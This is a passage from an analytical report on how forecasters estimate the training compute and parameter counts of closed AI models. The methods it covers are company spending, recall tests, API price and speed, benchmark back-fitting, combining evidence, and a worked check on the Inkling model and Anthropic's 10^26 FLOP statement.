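Anthropic released far fewer frontier models than that, so most of the money must have gone elsewhere or into a few much larger runs. Small experiments, failed runs and generating synthetic data all use research compute. For older models, Cottier and colleagues assumed that all of development took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, based on GPT-3, two open models of similar size and Meta's general computing infrastructure. Even with the upper figure, Anthropic's spending in the quarter would be enough for about 11 final runs of 10^26 FLOP at $2 an hour. The old multiplier therefore looks too low for a company that keeps most models below 10^26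 FLOP, unless the few above it are very large.

Experiments could plausibly take a growing share of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and extra compute is wasted if they have nothing worth testing. If AI tools let researchers write experiments faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to run them. Its spending could then rise steeply while its largest training run stayed the same size.

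The compute used to serve users may have grown even faster. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company needs compute to serve that demand, so the 60% research share from 2025 could easily be out of date. Anthropic has since proposed compute allocation as one of three public measures of AI development, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. A forecaster using this newer split still needs to know how many models shared the research portion.

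Comparisons between companies need an extra adjustment because customers can also use Claude and OpenAI's models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic pays for the compute used to run Claude on these platforms, so its spending includes that compute. OpenAI did not pay for the compute Microsoft used to offer OpenAI's models, at least before 2026. Epoch AI thinks the choice of what to count could change its estimates for the two companies by 10–25%.

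### Limits on growth

Company-level evidence is more useful for bounding how fast training compute can grow than for estimating the size of a single model. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. New capacity has grown more slowly recently. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

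OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's supply of chips. Its share of that supply can't keep rising indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

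A company's training runs could grow faster than its supply of chips for a while if it moved chips from experiments and users to its largest model. Llama 3 used the equivalent of 2–3% of Meta's chips, so there may be plenty of room to do this. Once a company had no more chips to move, its training runs could grow only as fast as its chip supply. Forecasters who extend fourfold growth into the 2030s should therefore state whether the extra compute comes from a larger fleet or from a larger share of the fleet.

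## Estimating size and compute from a model's answers, prices and scores

A company's chips and budget only loosely limit the size and training compute of any one of its models. Forecasters can narrow their estimates by studying the model itself. Anyone with an account can send questions to a closed model through its API (the interface that software uses to query it), time the replies and see what they cost. The answers, price, speed and benchmark scores are all some evidence of the model's size or training compute.

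### Recall of rare facts

A model can't work out the year a small museum opened by reasoning, so a model that gives the right year must have stored it. Published estimates of how much factual knowledge models can store range from 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Even if a model can narrow the museum's opening to a span of 500 years, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits, or roughly 2.5 to 4.5 parameters. A skill such as long division is different because one procedure handles every problem, and better training can fit that procedure into a smaller model.

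*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used this to estimate the size of closed models. Its test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, ranging from easy ones, such as the capital of Norway, to the hardest, such as which river the Bolshaya Khopa in northern Russia flows into. Many of the hard questions are about little-known computer scientists. Li ran the questions on six "landmark" models of increasing size and assigned each question to the tier of the first landmark that could answer it. The seventh tier holds the questions that none of them could answer.

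Li gave the test to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to the results:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log10(parameters in billions)

A tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points. The fit is good, with an R² of 0.91, meaning that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. To estimate a closed model's size, the forecaster solves the equation for the number of parameters. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%:

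(0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 ≈ 3.67, and 10^3.67 ≈ 4,700 billion parameters

To measure the error, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line and estimated the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of 3. But the estimate for NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B was seven times too high, and the estimate for Llama 4 Scout was 18 billion parameters when the model has 109 billion. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, so the estimates for closed models are best read as ranges.

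| Model | 90% band for total parameters |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5–15 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.1–11 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2–2.5 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

Even these bands are probably too narrow at the top, because very few of the open models have a trillion parameters or more. One that does, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 17 points higher when it could reason before answering, compared with an average gain of about 2 points. That 17-point difference would change its estimated size by a factor of 12.

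Ordinary benchmarks would be a poor substitute for Li's test in estimating model size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month among open models of the same size, so a forecaster relying on them would mistake a year of better training for a much larger model. On Li's test, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month between September 2023 and June 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

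#### Total parameters, not active ones

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 versus 0.41. This makes sense if the facts are spread across all the experts, because one question uses only a few experts at a time, but hundreds of questions on unrelated subjects use many more.

The difference may be smaller than those figures suggest. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) examined an earlier version of the study and noted that most of the mixture-of-experts models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters. A range this narrow lowers R² however strong the relationship is. When compared by error on held-out models instead, active parameters gave errors only about 13% larger.

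#### Refusals

A model that declines to answer gets no credit, even if it has stored the fact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, which correspond to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters on Li's line. But Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so most of the apparent drop in size probably comes from a change in how Anthropic trained the model to handle uncertainty.

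For a model that often refuses, the estimate is therefore a lower bound, and the upper end of the band is not a reliable upper limit. This applies to Claude Opus 4.8, which appears in the table as by far the smallest model.

Deducting points for wrong answers helps models that refuse to answer, but the size of the deduction is another arbitrary choice. Li's estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 is 538 billion parameters with no deduction and 1.5 trillion with a two-point deduction. The same change lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

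#### Three estimates for GPT-5.5

Scoring rules had an even larger effect in the first version of the study, which put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Each wrong answer lost a point, so small models that guessed freely could have had negative scores in the hard tiers. Li's code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper described the scores as unadjusted. This made the small models look better, flattened the line and inflated the estimates for the largest models.

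Sturb and LawrenceC removed the adjustment and 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. They estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They aren't confident in this figure either, and present it as evidence that the method is sensitive to such choices. Li replied that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models", then revised the paper to drop the penalty and report bands.

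Three analyses of similar data produced estimates of 9.7, 1.5 and 4.7 trillion parameters for one model. The revised band of 1.5 to 15 trillion includes all three, but the lowest estimate is right at its lower limit.

#### Shared mistakes

Wrong answers can also help show whether a new release came from a new pretraining run, which the EU filings leave unclear. Li looked at questions about rare facts that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Unrelated models almost never did, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which appear to share parameters, did so 56% of the time. Li treats a rate below 10% as a sign of separate training.

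That test classifies Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as coming from different runs. They gave the same wrong answer on about three of 33 questions, and a fourth match would have put them above the threshold. The LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* suggests that Anthropic has built on one pretrained model since Opus 4.0, and the test can't rule that out with counts this small.

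### Recall of famous books

Another test uses text that nearly every large model has seen many times. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) gave models fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and had them predict the next word. Larger models have room to memorise more of each text, so they get more words right.

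The fragments came in six lengths, from 4 to 24 words. For each text and length, Nikolić tried 100 random places and five wordings of the request, counting a success if any wording produced the right word. Four obscure recent texts provided a baseline for how well each model guesses words it hasn't memorised. Nikolić used the results both with and without this baseline subtracted, which gave 444 numbers per model.

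A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then reduced these numbers to the single score z that best separated the models. On 19 dense open models, the relationship with size was:

parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62 × z)

When Nikolić held out each dense model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size, so half the estimate serves as one lower bound. For a second, Nikolić compares models directly, inferring that a model has at least 111 billion parameters if it predicts the texts significantly better than a dense model of that size. The final bound is the higher of the two.

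The method assumes that developers' training data contain similar amounts of these texts. The results offer some support, since largely the same famous texts were easiest for each model to complete, while the easiest obscure texts varied much more between models.

Nikolić checked the bounds on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, and none exceeded the model's true size. This is encouraging, but a method that failed 17% of the time would still pass all 16 checks about once in 20 tries. The bounds ranged from 11% of the true size (for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro) to 86%, and there was no obvious way to tell in advance which would be close.

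For 21 closed models, the lower bounds were:

| At least this many billion parameters | Models |
|---|---|
| 433 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 405 | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash |
| 217 | GPT-5.3 |
| 124 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| 111 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 |
| 104 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3.6 Max |
| 49 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| 35 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen3.6 Flash |
| 27 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5 Flash |
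| 12 | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini |
| 2 to 9 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5.4 nano |

The figure of 405 billion parameters recurs because the largest dense models available for comparison are that size. Some closed models are missing because the test needs reasoning switched off, which isn't possible with OpenAI's o-series or Gemini Pro.

Nikolić concludes from the repeated lower bound of 111 billion parameters that OpenAI has kept its models under a "strict parameter ceiling". The evidence for this is weak, because models of very different sizes can have the same lower bound. Four of the open models also had a bound of 111 billion, but their true sizes ranged from 397 billion to 1 trillion.

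#### Where the two recall tests disagree

Most of these lower bounds are compatible with Li's bands. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the book test raises the bottom of the band from 240 to 405 billion parameters. It doesn't narrow the band for GPT-5.4, which already starts at three times the test's lower bound.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4 conflict. The top of Li's band would be about 160 billion parameters, well below the book test's minimum of 405 billion. Refusals on the factual test probably explain the gap, because a model has little reason to refuse to supply the next word of *Hamlet*. Refusals could also explain why Claude's small Haiku model seems to shrink between versions 3.5 and 4.5 on the factual test but not on the book test.

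Refusals don't explain why the two tests disagree about GPT-4.1. Li's central estimate for GPT-4.1 is almost three times the one for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Nikolić's unhalved estimate for GPT-4.1 is less than a quarter of the one for Sonnet. At least one of the tests must be affected by something besides size, such as differences in training data or in how well each model follows the request for a single word. A forecaster who doesn't know which test is affected shouldn't use either one alone to rank models from different companies.

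### Price and speed

Larger models need more chip time for each token, so they tend to be slower and more expensive. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, works out the relationship. Besides the two operations per active parameter that each token takes, a chip has to read the parameters from memory, but it can do the reading once for a whole batch of users' requests. For a dense model on one chip, the time for each step is whichever of these is longer:

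- reading: the size of the parameters in bytes / memory speed
- arithmetic: 2 × parameters × requests in the batch / operations per second

An H100 working with 16-bit numbers spends equal time reading the model's weights from memory and computing with them when it processes about 300 requests at once. In smaller batches, it spends most of its time reading, so each token costs more. Larger batches make users wait longer without reducing the cost per token.

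#### A ceiling from the price

A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, which sets a minimum cost per token. If a company isn't selling at a loss, its price therefore gives an upper bound on active parameters. In 2024, the hosting company Fireworks charged about 90 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 70B. At $2 an hour, 90 cents rents an H100 for 1,620 seconds, enough for 1.6 × 10^18 operations at full speed, or 1.6 × 10^12 per token. At two operations per parameter, the upper bound is 800 billion active parameters.

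The model has 70 billion parameters, so the ceiling is more than 11 times too high. Profit explains only a small part of the gap. Fireworks served the model at around 150 tokens a second, and high speeds require small batches spread across many chips, which wastes much of the chips' capacity. Allowing for that waste, Erdil estimates that Fireworks charged less than twice its chip costs.

#### Size from speed

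Splitting a model across more chips speeds up reading its weights from memory, but the chips then spend more time exchanging results. As a rule of thumb, the highest practical speed of a dense model is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. Starting from Llama 3 8B at 400 tokens a second, the rule predicts 135 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter model. Both predictions were consistent with the speeds leading providers achieved on Nvidia chips.

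Estimating a model's size from its speed squares any error. If a company's hardware is twice as fast as the forecaster assumed, the estimate will be a quarter of the true size. The company may also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. This raises the speed without changing the large model's size.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

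In mixture-of-experts models, price and speed reflect both active and total parameters. The amount of arithmetic depends only on active parameters, but the chips have to read every expert used by any request in a batch. If each token uses one expert in 20, a single request reads 5% of the experts, a batch of 20 reads about 64%, and a batch of 100 reads more than 99%.

The price of input tokens is a better guide to active parameters than the price of output tokens, because a model can process the tokens of a prompt together, so arithmetic makes up more of the cost of input than of output. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti use input prices in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, and find that these prices rise with parameter count among models of known size.

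#### How far to trust a price

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, shows how to estimate a model's size from its price and speed. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo reached about 55 tokens a second and cost $30. Erdil modelled smaller versions of GPT-4 on rented H200 chips and judged that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion total parameters. He thought this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

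That estimate depends on GPT-4 having 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has never confirmed. Still, the estimate has held up reasonably well. GPT-4o's score on Li's test corresponds to about 390 billion parameters, with a range of 120 billion to 1.2 trillion, and the book test gives at least 111 billion.

Newer models are harder to size this way because forecasters know less about how companies run them. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI had to use an open model, Kimi K2.6, to represent closed ones, and it warns that its results depend on number format and speculative decoding.

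A shortage of suitable hardware can also make a model look larger than it is, by making it slower and more expensive. The LessWrong post about Opus 4.8 suggests that Opus 4.0 and 4.1 were slow and expensive because Anthropic didn't yet have enough of the Amazon systems that could run them efficiently.

Profit margins distort price-based size estimates even more for closed models, because no rival can offer the same model for less. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average. Some of that gap may exist because closed models are larger, but a forecaster who ignored margins could overestimate a model's size several-fold.

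MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that the price of one open model often varied tenfold between providers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that neither total nor active parameters were enough to explain the listed prices of large models, partly because many providers seem to copy the developer's own price. MIRI did find that size predicted price well within a single provider's list, so comparing two models from one company is safer than calculating a model's size from one price.

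### Running benchmark scores backwards

Benchmark scores can give an estimate of compute without going through size at all. Epoch AI's procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of models with known training compute on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) that relates score to the logarithm of compute.
3. Read the curve backwards to find the compute that would normally produce the closed model's score.
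4. Take the median of the results across benchmarks.

Suppose a model's benchmark score is 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (log10 C − 24.5))), where C is its training compute in FLOP. A score of 80% then corresponds to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The curve is steepest in the middle, so a rise from 50% to 52% adds only about 10% to the compute estimate. It flattens near the top, where a rise from 95% to 97% adds about 80%. A benchmark that the best models have almost solved is therefore of little use for estimating their compute.

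Epoch AI tested the method by holding out models with known compute. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5, so a typical result falls between Epoch's "confident" and "likely" grades. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

#### What the estimate measures

The result is the compute that the reference models would have needed to get the same scores. It matches the closed model's true training compute only if that model used its compute about as efficiently as the reference models did. To make that more likely, Epoch AI restricted the comparison to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

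Training methods keep improving, so the estimate tends to be too high for models released later than the reference group. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to use this approach for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

Reinforcement learning causes a larger problem because it can raise scores far more than the same compute would have in pretraining. Reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. A curve fitted to models without reasoning would overestimate the training compute of reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore left reasoning models such as o1 out of its benchmark-based estimates, but doing so now excludes most leading models.

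Distillation makes the fit unreliable in a similar way, because a small model that learned from a much larger one can score well with little training compute. The recall tests should be less affected, since a small model can store only a limited number of facts, however good its teacher was.

#### Circular reasoning

Forecasters can't use compute estimates based on benchmark scores to learn how compute relates to capability, because the estimates already assume that relationship. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, but uses better methods, so the model scores as well as a reference model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The benchmark method would then give an estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. An analyst who later compares the model's scores with this estimate would find the expected performance and wrongly conclude that the developer's methods were no better than average, missing the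 fourfold improvement.

If a dataset contained many such models, compute would appear to predict scores better than it does, and algorithmic progress would look too slow. A forecast would have the same flaw if it inferred compute growth from rising scores and then used that growth to predict future scores.

Epoch AI tells users to exclude these models from any study of benchmarks and compute, and its database has a field that identifies them. In Epoch AI's 2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, seven compute estimates came entirely from benchmark scores, including those for well-known models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Excluding these models leaves even fewer closed models to study.

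### From size to compute

Each method measures something slightly different:

| Evidence | Quantity | Safest use |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | Total parameters | A band about 3 times either way; only a lower bound if the model often refuses |
| Famous books | Total parameters | Lower bound |
| Price | Active parameters | Upper bound, if the company isn't selling at a loss |
| Speed | A mixture of active and total parameters | Comparing models that run on similar hardware |
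| Benchmark scores | Compute that the reference models would have needed | Models without reasoning from about the same period as the reference models |

None of the size estimates gives training compute by itself. The compute formula needs active parameters and training tokens, but the recall tests measure total parameters.

Even if a forecaster knew a model's total parameter count, its training compute would remain uncertain, because open mixture-of-experts models vary widely in the share of parameters they use for each token. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters, or about 4%, while one version of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 uses 47 billion of 300 billion, or about 16%. At those shares, a model with 2 trillion parameters would use between 80 and 320 billion for each token. If it was trained on 15 to 60 trillion tokens, its training compute could be between 7 × 10^24 and 1.2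 × 10^26 FLOP. That range starts below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and ends above California's threshold for a frontier model.

If the estimate of 2 trillion parameters came from the factual recall test, the test's error would widen the compute range to between 2 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Reinforcement learning would add to the total. A low price might rule out the larger active parameter counts, but neither the price nor the model's answers provide a usable estimate of its training tokens. For most closed flagships, the only public figure for training tokens is the lower bound of 10 trillion on the EU form.

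## Combining the evidence on one model and checking the result

No single source shows how much compute went into a closed model, so forecasters combine several weak ones. The main danger is counting the same fact twice, which makes an estimate look more precise without making it more accurate. Working in a fixed order helps:

1. Write each fragment as a range or probability distribution for one quantity, such as active parameters.
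2. Trace each fragment to its origin and mark those that share one.
3. Multiply the probabilities from independent fragments. If several share an origin, use only the most direct.
4. If a definition is in doubt, widen the range until it covers every plausible reading.
5. Write down what evidence would show that the estimate is wrong.

### Multiplying independent evidence

Epoch AI's estimates for two older Claude models illustrate the third step. Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it relied on comments from Anthropic suggesting that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which it converted to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

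机器之心 reports that Anthropic's published curve shows the same pretraining loss, 0.279, for both models, so they may well share a pretraining run. If they do, and if later training added little, the benchmark scores and the cost are separate evidence about nearly the same quantity.

When each estimate of log10 C is a bell curve, multiplying the curves gives a new one centered on the weighted average of their means. Each estimate's weight is 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation, and the combined σ is one divided by the square root of the total weight.

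| Evidence | Central estimate (FLOP) | σ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 3.6 × 10^25 | 0.425 | 5.5 |
| Training cost | 3.3 × 10^25 | 0.291 | 11.8 |
| Combined | 3.4 × 10^25 | 0.240 | 17.3 |

The first σ comes from taking a fivefold error, about the worst in Epoch AI's tests of the benchmark method, as the edge of a 90% interval. The second comes from taking the cost range as a 90% interval. Adding the benchmark method to the cost estimate narrows the interval only slightly, from a factor of 3 either way to a factor of 2.5, and this gain disappears if the two models had different pretraining runs.

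### Evidence with a shared origin

Several of Epoch AI's other estimates depend on its figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which comes from secondhand reports. Epoch AI reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was similar to GPT-4, that Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that Claude Opus 4 was larger still. If the GPT-4 figure is twice the true value, the later estimates are probably too high as well. A smooth trend across them would be very weak evidence that they are accurate, because they share this source of error.

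Epoch AI's entry for Inflection-2.5, a 2024 chatbot model, shows how a separate fact can correct such an estimate. The developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, for which the developer had published a figure of 1.0 × 10^25. Epoch AI assumed that the better model had used at least as much compute, so it entered 1.0 × 10^25.

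The overlap is often only partial. Suppose two estimates each have a 90% interval of a factor of 10 either way. If their errors are independent, averaging the estimates on a log scale narrows the interval to a factor of 5.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it narrows only to a factor of 7.3, and if they are identical, it doesn't narrow at all. Nobody can measure this correlation for closed models, so it is worth trying two or three values.

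### A test with a known answer

The best way to check the procedure is to try it on a model whose developer has published the answer, without looking at that answer first. Thinking Machines Lab released an open model called Inkling in July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists 975 billion total parameters, 41 billion of them active. The company trained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*.

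Suppose a forecaster knows only that the model has between 500 billion and 1 trillion parameters and that its text data exceeds 10 trillion tokens. The token figure comes from Thinking Machines Lab's public EU filing for Inkling, *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), in which the company selected the largest size range for text, images, audio and video.

The parameter band is hypothetical because the EU summary has no field for parameters and the company replied that it had not signed the code of practice that includes the Model Documentation Form.

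Multiplying the two lower limits seems to give a safe minimum:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The published figures give much less:

6 × (4.1 × 10^10) × (4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The supposed minimum is 2.7 times the true value because the band counts total parameters, and even the bottom of the band is 12 times Inkling's active count. The token floor was 4.5 times too low, which partly cancelled this error.

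#### Allowing for inactive parameters

Each token passes through only six of Inkling's 256 ordinary experts, plus two that process every token. Other recent mixture-of-experts models are similarly sparse, as figures from Raschka and Willison (2026), in *67 posts tagged “training-data”*, show:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
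| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | 1 trillion | 35 billion | 3.5% |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash (Microsoft) | 137 billion | 5 billion | 3.6% |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 4.2% |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 12 billion | 4.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |

If the forecaster allows for an active share of 3% to 10%, the smallest active count is 15 billion parameters and the floor falls to 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Inkling's true compute is about 12 times higher, so this floor holds. Models with larger active shares, such as ERNIE 4.5, would also be above the floor, but one that activated less than 3% of its parameters could fall below it.

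#### From a floor to an estimate

A central estimate also needs an upper limit on tokens, which no filing provides. Suppose the forecaster assumes at most 60 trillion and spreads the probability evenly, on a log scale, across each of the ranges for total parameters, active share and tokens. The central estimate is then 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 1.9 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25.

The true value falls inside the interval, at about twice the central estimate. The forecaster would have given Inkling about a 21% chance of exceeding the EU's 10^25 threshold, and the published figures put it above that threshold. One test can't show whether such probabilities are well calibrated. A forecaster would have to repeat the exercise on a few dozen open models and check whether about nine in ten of the true values fall inside their intervals.

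The token range accounts for about 62% of the variance in this estimate, the active share for 28%, and the parameter band for 9%. Learning the exact total parameter count would therefore barely improve the estimate.

#### Checking the published answer

The known parameter count should also be checked against the model's memory requirement. Inkling's 16-bit version stores two bytes per parameter, so 975 billion parameters should take up 1.95 terabytes. The model card lists a minimum of 2 terabytes of chip memory, which is consistent with that size.

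The compute formula was designed for text, but Inkling was also trained on images, audio and video. According to Raschka, Inkling converts these into representations that enter the same network as text, so counting all 45 trillion tokens is reasonable. The separate networks that convert them add a little more compute.

The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which took most of the compute used after pretraining. Raschka reports more than 30 million rollouts (attempts at a task). Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If each attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, 30 million attempts would add about 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the pretraining total. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, they would add 9%.

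Inkling's total is only 11% above the EU threshold, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a forecaster should call Inkling borderline on pretraining alone. Including reinforcement learning and the compute used to generate any private synthetic data would put it further above the threshold.

The rest of the EU filing would have helped the forecaster very little. For model dependencies, the company wrote that Inkling is "the first version of its kind released". The company collected its latest data in July 2026, the month of release, so the forecaster could have inferred little from that date about when pretraining ended. The company also reported using synthetic data from "internal models and third party models" but didn't name any of them. Raschka reports that Kimi K2.5 was one.

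AIAL gave Inkling's filing a C+ and described it as nearly identical in structure to the one for Inkling-Small. Inkling is more than three times as large as Inkling-Small, but neither filing has a field that would show this difference.

### Anthropic's 10^26 ceiling

Estimates for closed models can't be checked against a known true value. The best recent partial check is Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many of them considerably less.

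#### Who made the statement

Sam McCandlish posted the statement on X on 4 December, and Jared Kaplan's essay on pretraining loss repeated it the same day, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). Two news reports credit different people, and both are right. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) credits McCandlish, while Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) credits Kaplan.

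The post, the essay and the news stories count as one piece of evidence for a forecaster, because two co-founders of the same company were presumably relying on the same internal records.

#### What compute it counts

backslashN reports that McCandlish confirmed in a follow-up post that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. This makes the ceiling much more informative, because if the figure covered only pretraining, reinforcement learning could have taken the total well above 10^26.

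Other parts of the definition remain unclear:

- **Synthetic data.** According to 机器之心, Kaplan distinguishes the compute in a single training run from the large amounts that developers still spend on experiments and synthetic data. A model below 10^26 on Anthropic's count could be above it on the EU's, which includes the compute behind private synthetic data.
- **Earlier training.** Vladimir Nesov, commenting under backslashN's post, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI both continue pretraining models they have already released. If so, it matters whether Anthropic's count for the newer model includes the original run.
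- **Teacher models.** Nesov also suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. Anthropic could reasonably leave the teacher's compute out of the student's total.

A forecaster could allow for the first two by raising the ceiling to, say, 2 × 10^26 FLOP when comparing Claude with a figure that includes everything. The factor of two is a guess, but it is better than assuming the definitions match.

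#### Which models it covers

The exceptions to "most" are probably among the largest Claude models, so the ceiling is least reliable for Mythos and Fable and most reliable for small models such as Haiku, where few forecasters needed it.

The statement could be true even if all of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceed 10^26, as long as the smaller releases outnumber them. But it also covers some models that advanced the frontier, so the models below 10^26 can't all be minor ones. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below 10^26, Opus 5 might be below it, and Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 may be above it.

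Anthropic's policy position is also some evidence for a lower limit. Since June 2026 the company has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects the change to bring more Claude models under regulation and to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Unless Anthropic meant only future models, several Claude models must lie between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

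#### How it compares with earlier estimates

Epoch AI's public estimates for Claude stop in mid-2025:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Training cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative, by comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative, by comparison with other large models |

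Anthropic's statement covers only models released in 2026, so it doesn't contradict any of these. But it conflicts with what forecasters would have expected next. If Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and compute grew fourfold a year, a flagship released a year later would have taken 6 × 10^26.

How surprising the ceiling is depends on how confident the forecaster was in that figure. With the factor-of-31 interval that Epoch AI attaches to speculative estimates, the flagship already had a 20% chance of being below 10^26, so the disclosure is only a mild surprise. With a factor of 3, the chance would have been about 0.4%, and the disclosure would come close to refuting the estimate.

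Nesov's revision shows how a ceiling can affect several assumptions at once. The earlier guess for the Opus 4 models was 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

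If the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, compute rises with the square of the parameter count, so cutting the parameter count by about 29% halves compute. Halving the ratio as well reduces compute to a quarter of the original.

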